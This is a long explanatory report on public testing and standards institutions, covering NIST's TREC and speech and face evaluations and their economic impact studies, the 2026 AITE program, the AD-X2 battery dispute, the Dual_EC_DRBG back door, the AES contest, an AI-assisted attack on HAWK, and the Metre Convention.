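The United States is a rough comparison. It built a $200 million electrical industry without a national laboratory, and its exports of manufactured goods nearly doubled in the 1890s. Weston's cell and alloy came from that industry. So a country could be very good at electrical technology without leading in metrology, although the lack of a laboratory led to lawsuits, delays and the expense of sending instruments to Berlin.

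The case that the institute helped industry is strongest for instrument makers. Cochrane reports that the German instrument and optical glass industries employed 13,600 people in 760 firms, tripled their exports in about a decade, and openly acknowledged the institute's help. The firms averaged 18 people, too few to run a standards laboratory or to be known to buyers abroad. A cheap certificate from a famous institute could plausibly have won them orders, and American makers' trouble selling without one supports this. Nobody has shown how much of the export growth the certificates explain. They were probably worth less to a company the size of Siemens's, which could afford its own laboratories.

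Foreign imitation, which Carhart considered the best proof of the institute's success, shows that other governments believed in it. Britain and the United States caught up quickly, with their own institutes in place within 14 years of the German one. The American institute began with less than a third of what Germany had spent on land, buildings and equipment. If German industry had owed its position mainly to the institute, it should have begun to lose ground as the copies came into service, but German electrical and chemical companies remained among the world's leaders until 1914. The copies may have needed longer to match the original's skill and reputation, but more likely most of German industry's advantage had come from elsewhere.

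## What public test campaigns returned: text search, speech and face recognition

Since 1987 NIST has run public tests of software that transcribes speech, searches text or recognizes faces. These tests are the closest precedent for public AI evaluation, because NIST had to score what software did without a reference standard like the kilogram. They also left better evidence than Germany's institute did, because NIST kept error rates for decades and paid outside economists to estimate what researchers would have lost without the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), its yearly test of search software.

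### The common task method

An AI boom collapsed in the early 1980s, and American funding for speech and language research dried up. Charles Wayne of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, revived it in the mid-1980s by making evaluation the center of the program. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that nobody could have funded any other kind of program in America at the time. According to a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the tests began as a guard against fraud.

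The arrangement became known as the common task method. A sponsor sets one problem, releases some of the data for practice and withholds the rest for testing. An evaluator with no entry in the contest scores every system on the same metric. Withholding the test data matters because software can do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones, and a developer who has seen the answers can tune a system to them without learning anything about the problem.

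The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, scored DARPA's speech program. Pallett, in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, planned to use both recordings and people speaking live. The usual metric for speech is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system replaced with a different word, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the person spoke. A system that replaces 6 words, drops 3 and inserts 1 in a 100-word passage has an error rate of 10%.

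The AAAS abstract suggests that the tests mattered most because they made it easier for newcomers to enter the field and helped researchers learn from each other faster. A small laboratory could rely on a good score instead of a famous name, much as a small German thermometer maker could rely on a certificate from Charlottenburg.

### Error rates over time

The best systems improved a great deal in all of these campaigns:

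| Task | Error | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing broadcast news | Word error rate | 27% (1995) | 13.5% (1998) |
| Transcribing telephone conversations | Word error rate | 35% (1997) | 4.3% (2021) |
| Deciding whether two photos show the same person | Genuine matches rejected, when 1 in 1,000 false matches gets through | 79% (1993) | 0.3% (2010) |
| Finding a person in a large photo database | Failed searches | 5% (2010) | 0.2% (2018) |

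*Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an account of NIST's speech tests, reports that the error rate on broadcast news halved over three years.

Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable because the tests changed. NIST's *SDR Evaluation Approach*, on searching recorded speech, lists greater realism and difficulty each year among its principles. Making the tests harder is sensible if the aim is to advance research, but the same error rate in two different years can then represent different levels of skill. In face recognition, the photographs also got better, so some of the improvement is due to better cameras.

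Another problem with the 4.3% error rate for telephone speech is that the test data were no longer hidden from developers. The test was a good one when NIST first ran it in 2000, but by 2021 it had been public for two decades. Most of its speakers also appear in the training data, and the developers tuned their system's settings on the test itself. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) doubted that the very low error rates then reported on speech benchmarks reflected performance on real conversation.

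A single score can also hide differences in error rates between groups. In 2019 NIST broke down its face recognition results by ethnicity and found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Church and Hestness worry more generally that evaluation can become "mindless metrics", with researchers publishing better numbers but little explanation of them.

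A falling error rate also doesn't show that the test caused the fall, since computers got faster and training data grew. NIST itself attributed the big improvement in face searches between 2014 and 2018 to convolutional neural networks, a technique that had succeeded in 2012 on ImageNet, an image recognition contest run by university researchers. ImageNet supports the case for the common task method, but it also shows that the method doesn't require a government laboratory.

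### One year of TREC

Before TREC, the largest collection that search researchers commonly shared held about 12,000 documents. Gerard Salton of Cornell University had developed statistical methods for ranking documents, and in the late 1980s he lobbied the search company DIALOG to adopt them. DIALOG hesitated because nobody had tested them on a large collection. This history comes from *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), which NIST commissioned.

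Wayne, now running a DARPA program on text, asked Donna Harman of NIST to build a larger test collection. Harman assembled about 750,000 documents and proposed an open contest using them. Twenty-five organizations took part in 1992 and 117 in 2005, the most in any year the study recorded.

The TREC year begins in November, when researchers propose "tracks", separate contests on problems such as legal search or spam. A committee chooses among them in December. Participants sign up by February, get the documents around March and the queries in May or June. They then have six to eight weeks to submit a ranked list of documents for each query, which leaves little time to rebuild a system around the queries. Assessors, many of them former intelligence analysts, judge the results over the summer. NIST returns the scores in early fall, and in November everyone meets on its Maryland campus to discuss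 what worked and what failed.

To score a list, NIST has to know which documents are relevant, and nobody can read 750,000 documents for every query. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed a way around this in Britain in 1975, but never got the money to build their collection. The method is called pooling:

1. Take the top 100 documents from each system's list for a query.
2. Merge the lists and remove duplicates.
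3. Have an assessor read every document in the pool and mark it relevant or not.
4. Treat every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

If 30 systems contribute, the assessor reads at most 3,000 documents, or 0.4% of the collection. The weakness of this method is that it penalizes a later system for finding a relevant document that all 30 missed.

Many tracks score systems by mean average precision. Suppose a query has three relevant documents and a system ranks them first, third and sixth. The share of documents so far that are relevant is one out of one at the first rank, two out of three at the third, and three out of six at the sixth. The average of 1, 0.67 and 0.5 is 0.72, and the system's score is the mean of such averages over all the queries.

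Two assessors will often disagree about whether a document is relevant. Ellen Voorhees of NIST found in 2000 that swapping one assessor's judgments for another's changed the scores but seldom changed which system did better. Researchers could therefore use TREC to say with some confidence that one system beat another, but could say much less about what a score of 0.72 meant. TREC's reference also depended partly on the systems under test, which metrologists would not accept in a physical standard such as the kilogram. TREC was still useful for tracking progress. When Salton's successors at Cornell reran each year's version of their system on the 1992 collection, they found improvements of 20% to 25% a year.

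### Putting a price on TREC

The economic study was done for Gregory Tassey, the NIST economist behind the term infratechnology. Rowe and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RTI International, surveyed search researchers through the mailing lists of TREC and a professional society. They received 404 responses, 93 of them from people at US organizations, including 61 at universities or academic laboratories and 28 at companies. NIST had argued in its survey plan that search researchers were best placed to judge TREC's effects. But these researchers also benefited from TREC, and Rowe and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was somewhat biased.

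The economists first meant to ask how much more people would have spent without TREC. In interviews, researchers couldn't answer, and some said they would have worked on something else entirely. So the survey used a bidding game. It asked whether TREC had been worth at least a certain sum to the respondent's organization, then raised the sum after a "yes" or lowered it after a "no" until the answer changed. The sum was:

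Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is the annual fee for joining a consortium that distributes language data. The study put this fee at $200,000 for a company and $20,000 for a university. N is the number of search researchers in the organization, R is the share of them the respondent could speak for, and V is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000. P is a percentage that started at 50%, and X is the number of years the organization had used TREC.

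A company with ten researchers, all known to the respondent, and ten years of use would therefore have faced an opening bid of $9.3 million, or $2 million even with P at zero. People asked to value something unfamiliar tend to stay near the first number they hear, and the study acknowledges that its starting points may have influenced the answers. Company answers made up $90 million of the $105 million in reported benefits. Only 13 respondents at US search companies gave a figure, and one put TREC's value at $27.6 million, nearly as much as the program had cost.

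The economists then scaled up the answers in proportion to research spending, to cover organizations that hadn't responded, and estimated total benefits of $153 million for 1991 to 2009. Running TREC cost $29.0 million, and participants spent another $1.0 million on fees and travel, so undiscounted benefits were about 5.1 times costs. All these sums are in 2009 dollars. One sentence in the study gives the program's cost as $41.7 million, but the itemized figures add up to $29.0 million, and three of the same economists use the lower figure in a later paper (Link, Rowe and Wood, 2011). With the higher figure, the ratio would be about 3.6.

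NIST paid $11.2 million of this. DARPA paid $5.9 million, other government agencies (including the National Security Agency and the CIA) paid $10.1 million, and organizations outside government paid $1.9 million. Although more than half the money came from agencies other than NIST, several of them in defense and intelligence, NIST could still describe TREC's results as openly shared.

### How much credit the program deserves

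A dollar of benefit in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, so economists discount later sums before adding them up. If Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t and r is the discount rate, then the net present value (NPV) and benefit-cost ratio (BCR) are:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

BCR = [Σ Bₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ] ÷ [Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ]

Suppose a program costs 10 now and brings benefits of 4 a year for the next five years. At 7%, the rate that the US budget office specified for the TREC study, those benefits are worth 16.4 today. The net present value is 6.4 and the benefit-cost ratio is 1.64. But if half of the benefits would have come without the program, it deserves credit for only 8.2. The ratio falls to 0.82, and the program has lost money. The result therefore depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the program, which nobody can observe.

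For TREC, Rowe and colleagues calculated a benefit-cost ratio of 3.35 from the reported benefits and 5.07 from the scaled-up ones, with net present values of $37 million and $65 million. NIST has since told TREC's participants that every dollar spent brought $3 to $5 in benefits. Even if respondents had overstated TREC's value threefold, the program would still have broken even on the lower figure.

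The study also gives an internal rate of return, the discount rate at which the net present value would be zero. The rate is 250% on the scaled-up benefits, mostly because of the first few years. TREC cost $753,000 in 1991 and was producing millions in benefits by 1993. At that rate, a dollar of benefit in 2000 counts for about a thousandth of a cent, so the figure is almost useless for judging whether the later spending was worthwhile.

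More depends on the assumption that without TREC no similar program would have existed anywhere for the whole period. Rowe and colleagues admit that another agency might eventually have created one. Japan and Europe did start similar campaigns around 2000, though they modeled them on TREC. If an equivalent program had started elsewhere in 1998, TREC's reported benefits up to 1997, $17.7 million, would still be 2.4 times its costs up to then. But the $22.7 million spent from 1998 on would have bought much less than the study credits it with, so the case for starting TREC is stronger than the case for funding it in every later year.

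The best-known finding, on web search, is the weakest. Respondents estimated that better search engines let people find things 215% faster in 2009 than in 1999, and on average credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. The study calculated that Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching without TREC, but sensibly left those hours out of its benefit-cost ratio. Search researchers are poorly placed to judge how much TREC contributed to Google. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told the economists that TREC had mattered less to web search from the early 2000s because its collections were too small, though he praised it for reviving the field. In about 1994, Varian had pointed Eric Brewer, then an assistant professor at Berkeley, toward the university's search researchers, and Brewer built the search engine Inktomi on a formula that one of them had published at TREC.

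### Who gained

Foreign researchers also took part in TREC, which was open to them. Of the 246 respondents who gave their location and type of organization, 153 worked outside the United States. They rated TREC about as important to their own research as those in the United States did, and by 2008 they were using it slightly more.

But American organizations put a much higher dollar value on it, $1.6 million on average against $0.3 million for foreign ones. Multiplying these averages by the number of respondents suggests that roughly three-quarters of the reported value went to the United States. This estimate is rough, since some respondents shared an employer and the survey reached whoever was on the mailing lists. Still, it is some evidence that a country can pay for an open program and keep most of the benefit. This is probably because the United States already had the large search companies,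 not because TREC favored them. If a country without such an industry had paid for the same program, most of the returns could have gone to companies in California.

NIST's face recognition tests, by contrast, gave American vendors no obvious advantage. Developers from China, Russia, Japan and France entered and often placed at or near the top, which gave them an official American ranking to show customers. In October 2019 the US government put two of the Chinese entrants, Yitu and Megvii, on its trade blacklist over surveillance in Xinjiang. American agencies did gain as buyers, because they could see which products worked. Whether an open test helps national industry seems to depend on how strong that industry already is.

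### Other impact studies, and why the ratios run high

TREC's benefit-cost ratio is modest compared with those of other NIST work. NIST has commissioned dozens of impact studies since the early 1990s, with ratios ranging from about 3 to 1 for thermocouple calibration to 113 to 1 for reference materials that let refiners and power plants measure sulfur in fuel. A 2018 study credited one encryption standard with $250 billion in benefits. In Britain, a 1999 review by PA Consulting valued the benefits of the National Measurement System at around 0.8% of GDP.

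NIST had reason to want such numbers. Semerjian and Watters wrote in 1998 that pressure to balance the federal budget meant metrology programs had to win support, and they pointed to formal impact studies as evidence of what the programs achieved. But SSTI's *Methods for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Government R&D* summarizes a report finding that the field had for decades lacked methods that were both rigorous and widely applicable.

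The largest problem is probably selection, because an agency has little reason to pay for a study of a program that disappointed. If ten programs cost 10 each, and one returns 50 while the others return 2 each, a study of the successful one will report a return of 5 times its cost, although the ten together returned only 0.68 times theirs. Usefulness varied even within TREC, where 74% of respondents who used the web track called it very important to their research, compared with 16% for the spam track. Congress would learn much more from an average return across all of NIST's programs, including the failures, than from another study of a success, but nobody has calculated that average.

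Most of these studies also rely on beneficiaries' accounts of what they would have done otherwise, and people who received a service for free have no reason to give low estimates of its value. Some of the benefits also go to other countries. The TREC study was meant to count only American benefits, but it scaled up its company figures using worldwide research spending, including what those companies spent abroad, because better data weren't available.

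Another group of economists avoids surveys by looking at whole economies. They count the documentary standards in a national catalog each year and estimate an equation such as:

ln(Y/L) = a + α ln(K/L) + β ln(S) + ct

Y/L is output per worker, K/L is capital per worker, S is the number of standards and t is time. β is the percentage by which output per worker rises when the number of standards rises by 1%. A 2005 study for Britain's trade ministry estimated β at about 0.05 and attributed 13% of the growth in British productivity since 1948 to standards. A 2015 study for the British Standards Institution, which sells standards, estimated β at about 0.11 and attributed 37% of the growth since 1921 to standards.

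Two estimates that far apart for the same country suggest that the method can't settle the question. The number of standards and output per worker both rose for most of the century, as did many other things, and an industry growing for other reasons will write more standards. Counting the standards in a catalog also gives a specification for screw threads the same weight as one for measuring radiation, so even a reliable β would be little help in estimating the value of a measurement laboratory.

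The TREC study is better evidence than either the very high ratios or the growth equations. It shows that a cheap, open and well-run test probably repaid its cost, but not that public tests in general return five dollars for every dollar spent.

### NIST tries it again in 2026

In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which returns to testing on withheld data. In its first three tasks, models that handle both images and text analyze images from quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). The program's road map describes two kinds of participant (NIST, 2026). Data providers contribute a task and a dataset that no one else can access, and learn how leading models perform. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST plans to publish each score with its uncertainty and eventually to expand from three tests to hundreds. AITE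 began with results from a single model, whereas the first TREC drew 25 organizations.

AITE is designed to keep test questions from leaking into models' training data, which was barely a problem for TREC. It therefore withholds both its questions and its answers from developers. NIST's later face recognition tests did the same by running developers' software on photographs the developers never saw. This works if companies give NIST a copy of the model, but if a company only lets NIST reach its model over the internet, the company's servers will receive every test question.

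Secrecy also reduces the return on public spending. TREC published its test collections and judgments after each round, and researchers valued these most, with 85% of users calling the collections very important to their work, compared with 55% for the workshops. Nearly half of the respondents had used the collections for tasks that TREC never studied. Outsiders can't reuse data that NIST must keep secret, so each dollar spent on an AITE test will probably benefit fewer people than a dollar spent on TREC. An AITE score also goes out of date when a company releases a new model, while some TREC collections stayed useful for years.

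In return, AITE's scores should be harder to inflate than those on a public benchmark. However, NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though they suggest that some generalization might become possible once there are many more tests.

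## Two crises of independence at the US standards agency: a battery additive and an encryption standard

A bad TREC score seldom threatened anyone's livelihood, so few people had reason to attack NIST for publishing one. Other work has exposed the agency to much more pressure. In 1953 the Secretary of Commerce forced out the director of the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, after the bureau's tests hurt a small manufacturer. Sixty years later, leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had planted a weakness in a NIST encryption standard. The bureau's measurements in the 1953 case were sound, but NIST had failed to act on warnings about the encryption standard.

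### Testing a packet of salts

In 1952 the bureau spent about $25,000, or 0.05% of its budget, on tests for agencies that policed advertising and mail fraud. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the official history, describes how the bureau nearly lost its director over one of the products it tested.

A lead-acid car battery left discharged for too long forms hard crystals of lead sulfate, which make it difficult to recharge. Salesmen had offered remedies since at least 1915. The bureau began testing these remedies in 1919 and had never found one that helped. Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, insisted that his powder, Battery AD-X2, was different. The bureau's chemists found it was a mixture of magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt) and sodium sulfate (Glauber's salt). But Ritchie had many satisfied customers, some of them at military bases, and the support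 of Merle Randall, a retired Berkeley chemist who had co-written a standard textbook.

The customers had often seen a real improvement. Ritchie's instructions told them to clean the terminals, top up the liquid and charge the battery slowly. The historian Martin (2025) explains that those steps could revive a weak battery without any powder. To find out what the powder added, somebody had to give other batteries the same treatment without it.

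The bureau's policy was not to name commercial products in public. In 1950 it made an exception and let the National Better Business Bureau, which campaigned against false advertising, announce that AD-X2 had shown no benefit. Sales rose at first because *Newsweek* and several trade magazines took the small manufacturer's side. After the standards bureau published its own findings in January 1951, Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 within the year. His distributors wrote to Congress, and 28 senators wrote to the standards bureau.

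Allen Astin, the new director, tried to settle the matter in 1952 with a test that followed Ritchie's procedure, except for changes that Astin believed he and Ritchie had agreed on. Staff added AD-X2 to half of the batteries, chosen at random. Only Astin knew which ones, so the people taking the measurements could not favor either group. Afterward, a panel that included Ritchie's experts examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart.

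Ritchie rejected the result because of a dispute over the density of the acid in the test cells. He had wanted staff to replace some of the acid with water in any cell where the liquid became too dense. But AD-X2 made the liquid denser, so this rule could have diluted the treated cells but not the untreated ones, spoiling the comparison. Astin thought he and Ritchie had compromised on a higher density limit and equal treatment for all the cells, but he had nothing in writing, and Ritchie called the change "a ruinous deviation".

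In December the staff of the Senate's small business committee announced that tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supported Ritchie. MIT had drawn no conclusion about the product's value, and the press release left out a comment by an MIT scientist who could not connect the effects with any benefit in normal use. When the bureau repeated the work, it confirmed one of eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging in very weak acid.

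### The play of the marketplace

On February 24, 1953, the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders, stamped "Fraudulent". It ended the returns three days later at the request of Sinclair Weeks, the new Secretary of Commerce. People at one of Weeks's companies believed that AD-X2 had revived a battery the company had already replaced for $1,300. In March his assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, stopped the bureau from distributing information about battery additives and then told Astin to resign.

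Weeks told the Senate committee that the bureau's staff were not objective enough because "they discount entirely the play of the market place". His better argument was that although the bureau had no power to regulate, the Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission acted on its findings, and a small firm could hardly afford to fight them. Astin answered, correctly, that the bureau only found facts and left regulation to others, but its findings could still lead the Post Office to stop a manufacturer's mail.

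The appeal to the market was weaker. Edward Thye, who chaired the committee, kept telling Astin that repeat buyers "can't be all fools". Repeat purchases are good evidence when buyers can see what a product does. Ritchie's customers saw a battery recover after they had added a powder and charged it slowly, but few had tried the slow charge alone, so most could not tell which had helped. Astin suggested that a fleet owner could learn something by treating half the fleet's batteries and checking both halves monthly, but he did not persuade the senators. Martin thinks their question about satisfied users was fair, and Astin could only reply that answering it would take market research, which the bureau did not do.

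The law did little to protect Astin, who served at the president's pleasure. His predecessor had resigned in 1951 under attack from the House Un-American Activities Committee, as NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* recounts, and the bureau's basic funding was falling. Astin survived because the government needed people who took his side. Dozens of scientific organizations condemned the firing, according to Martin. As many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to quit, and the head of its weapons work warned that losing them would set back the country's guided missile program.

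Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests. The academy's president, Detlev Bronk, sat on the Visiting Committee, a panel of outside scientists that Congress had created to oversee the bureau. Bronk refused to organize the review unless Astin stayed on in the meantime. Weeks agreed on April 17, one day before Astin's resignation was to take effect, and reinstated him in August. In October the academy's reviewers called the bureau's battery testing "excellent" and found AD-X2 "without merit".

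The government never fully accepted that finding. The Post Office canceled its fraud order in August 1953, citing conflicting scientific testimony. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint in 1956, after an examiner ruled that customers' testimony counterbalanced the scientific evidence. Martin concludes that the scientists won control of their institutions but not the argument about the battery additive. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) remained restricted until NIST cleared it for release in 2015. In 1953 Bureau staff began a tiny version of the field test that the senators had wanted, putting three treated and three untreated cells back into ordinary service. Ten and a half years later, the treated cells had 3.5% of the capacity of the untreated ones.

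After the affair, the bureau gradually stopped testing commercial products. CAISI later did similar work, publishing assessments of named AI models until the government dismissed its director and halted its reports in 2026. Astin had an advantage that AI testers lack, because everyone agreed on what battery capacity was.

### A generator with a possible back door

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess. Software usually makes them with a generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long series of random-looking bits. Anyone who can predict those bits can work out the keys and read the messages.

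In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four such generators. The NSA had supplied two of them, including one called Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST had reason to want the agency's help. A 2002 law makes NIST responsible for the security standards of civilian federal computer systems and, as NIST explains, directs it to consult agencies such as the NSA. The NSA had also improved encryption before. In the 1970s it suggested changes to the Data Encryption Standard (DES) that outsiders viewed with suspicion. Years later, academics discovered a powerful method of attack and realized that the changes had protected DES against it. But the NSA had also pushed for a key of 56 bits instead of the proposed 64, which made DES 256 times easier to break by trying every key. The agency both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so its advice can serve either purpose.

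Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have defined a way to add such points, and so to multiply a point by a whole number. For the large numbers used in cryptography, multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator holds a secret number s. At each step it calculates the point sQ and releases most of the digits of one coordinate as its random bits. It also calculates sP, which supplies the next value of s.

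Now suppose that whoever chose the constants started with Q, picked a secret number d, and set P = dQ. That person can reconstruct sQ from the generator's output and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The result gives the generator's next secret number and therefore all later output. The generator withholds some bits of each coordinate, but only 16 on its smallest curve, so an attacker would need to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Such a d exists for any usable pair of points, so inspecting P and Q does not reveal whether anyone knows it.

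The NSA chose P and Q, and told NIST only that it had generated them in a secure, classified way. Members of the industry committee drafting a parallel standard discussed the possible back door in 2005. In 2006 researchers found that the output was also slightly biased, which alone should have disqualified the generator. Holding back more bits would have removed the bias and made the back door impractical, since each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker must try. The NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST accepted its word.

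Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the problem in 2007, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote about it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had "no evidence" that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. It had already added a way for users to generate their own constants and prove that they contained no back door. But products had to include the NSA's constants to pass NIST's validation program. The alternative seems never to have been used, according to *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey 2015), by a NIST cryptographer who later worked on the problem.

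### What the reviewers found

In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One document described a program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, the press alleged that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to put a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. Within days NIST told people to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 it withdrew its support.

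The practical harm is hard to estimate. More than 50 NIST-validated products included the generator, and some versions of a popular encryption library from the company RSA used it by default. But FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reports that few people used it, because experts had long been suspicious of it. The damage to NIST's reputation was greater, since foreign customers had relied on its standards when they bought American products.

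NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), the successor to the panel that had defended Astin, for an outside review. VCAT's review, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), drew on individual reports by seven experts. Edward Felten of Princeton thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a back door, but believed NIST had acted in good faith. Steven Lipner of Microsoft noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had confirmed the Snowden allegations.

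Felten argued that the decision would have been a mistake even if the NSA had been honest, because the possibility of a back door discouraged people from adopting the standard. NIST could have removed the doubt by choosing new constants at random in a public ceremony. As one of its employees told the reviewers, NIST had asked whether the algorithm had a back door, when it should have asked whether to publish an algorithm that could have one.

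VCAT recommended that NIST develop its standards more openly, use public competitions where appropriate and hire more specialists. NIST could still consult the NSA, but it needed to be able to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. VCAT also recommended that NIST seek changes to the consultation requirement wherever it interfered with developing the best standard. The law's vague wording was only part of the problem. NIST had employed nobody with expertise in elliptic curves at the time of Dual_EC_DRBG, so even complete legal independence would not have enabled it to check the NSA's mathematics.

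NIST promised to name the NSA as a coauthor of any document it helped write, and to publish a response to every public comment. Kelsey thought such rules would help but were mostly not enough without more independent expertise and a change in NIST's culture.

AI testers have a similar problem, since companies know much more about their own models than an agency with CAISI's budget can easily find out. Dual_EC_DRBG shows how easily a tester can come to depend on an interested party that knows more, though it is not evidence that AI companies or the intelligence agencies would sabotage an AI test.

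### An open contest with a Belgian winner

NIST had already used a better process to choose an encryption standard. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for DES. Each design had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and its inventors had to let everyone use it without royalties if it won. Fifteen designs qualified in 1998. Their inventors and other cryptographers then tried to break them and presented the results at public conferences in California, Rome and New York.

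NIST cut the field to five finalists in 1999. The next year it chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over finalists that included designs from IBM and RSA. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. The NSA tested how fast the finalists ran in hardware, and in 2003 it approved AES for protecting classified information. But Daemen and Rijmen had published their reasons for the design, including its constants, so people could assess it without having to trust the NSA's judgment.

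There is no mathematical proof that AES is secure, and NIST could not measure its security the way it measures a length. NIST could instead cite years of failed attacks by people who would have become famous if they had succeeded. Lipner and Vint Cerf of Google, both 2014 reviewers, cited the contest as a model for NIST's later work.

*The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996–2017*, a 2018 study commissioned by NIST, attributed $250 billion in benefits to AES. Leech, Ferris and Scott surveyed organizations that made or used encryption, and their most cautious estimate put the benefits at 29 times the costs. Extending the survey's results to the whole economy raised the ratio to 1,976, so most of the $250 billion comes from that extension. Both ratios also depend on what people would have done without AES. Banks and software companies already had a slower method called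 Triple DES, and they might eventually have agreed on something better without NIST. The contest that produced AES was probably an excellent investment, but the study does not establish its return to within even a factor of ten.

AES is also a difficult case for the idea of competitive infrastructure, because the United States paid for the contest, Belgians won it, and anyone can use the result for free. American companies still gained, because they could sell products with encryption that foreign customers trusted. Lipner warned in 2014 that suspicion of NIST's standards would hurt those companies abroad. If he was right, the United States benefited partly because NIST was willing to choose a foreign design and let foreigners inspect its work.

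### HAWK and the limits of expert review

Quantum computers could one day forge the digital signatures that now prove who sent a message or wrote a program, so NIST has been evaluating replacements in public, much as it did with AES. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on one candidate, HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack while working with one researcher. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day,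 according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

NIST had taken six years after the public warning of 2007 to advise against Dual_EC_DRBG. The comparison with HAWK is a little unfair, because Shumow and Ferguson could show only that a back door was possible, while the attack on HAWK worked regardless of its designers' intentions. Still, HAWK's designers had published everything an attacker needed and had no installed products to protect, whereas the Defense Department's existing use of Dual_EC_DRBG was one of NIST's reasons for leaving it unchanged.

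If a model can find in 60 hours an attack that specialists missed in two years of review, a design that has survived only human attackers deserves less confidence, and NIST will need to use such models in its own reviews.

An AI evaluation is harder to open to this kind of review. Anyone can download the full description of a signature scheme and check a claimed attack on it, but outsiders cannot inspect the internal workings of the leading commercial AI models. Tests such as NIST's AITE must also keep their questions secret to remain useful. Companies replace their AI models within months, whereas cryptographers have been attacking the same Rijndael design since 1998.

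## Two older ways of making measurements count across borders: the Metre Convention and test-ban seismology

Cryptographers in other countries could trust the Advanced Encryption Standard because they had tried to break it themselves. Most measurements need another basis for trust abroad, since a factory in Brazil can't send experts to every foreign laboratory that calibrates a part it buys. Trading partners developed one through the Metre Convention of 1875 and a mutual recognition arrangement of 1999. The United States and the Soviet Union, which each suspected the other would cheat, came to rely on seismographs when they tried to ban nuclear tests.

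### The bureau at Sèvres

Seventeen countries signed the Metre Convention in Paris on May 20, 1875. They agreed to use the same standard meter and kilogram, and to pay for a laboratory, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), to keep the originals. The bureau is still at its original site in Sèvres, outside Paris. Schow (2021) recounts in *A universal language for the world* that each member got a copy of the meter, and that West Germany used copy number 23 as its national standard until 1960.

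Delegates of the member states meet every few years as the General Conference on Weights and Measures. Between meetings, the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), a group of 18 metrologists from 18 countries, supervises the bureau. In March 2026 one of its vice-presidents was American and another member was Chinese, according to CIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026).

The conference sets the members' total contribution for about four years at a time. The bureau divides that total among 64 states by taking the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget, removing countries that haven't joined the convention, and rescaling the rest to 100% (BIPM, 2025). It then applies a ceiling and a floor, which were 9.086% and 0.454% for 2019 to 2024. Members owed about €13.2 million in 2024, so the largest contributors paid about €1.2 million each and the smallest about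 €60,000. The United States and China together pay more than 40% of the UN's regular budget, but the ceiling keeps the bureau from depending that heavily on them.

If a state goes more than three years without paying, the other states advance its share and are repaid if it settles its debt. In 2026 Iran was paying off its arrears to avoid suspension in January 2027. The bureau's total income in 2025 was €15.3 million, about a quarter of what Britain planned to spend on its AI Security Institute a year later.

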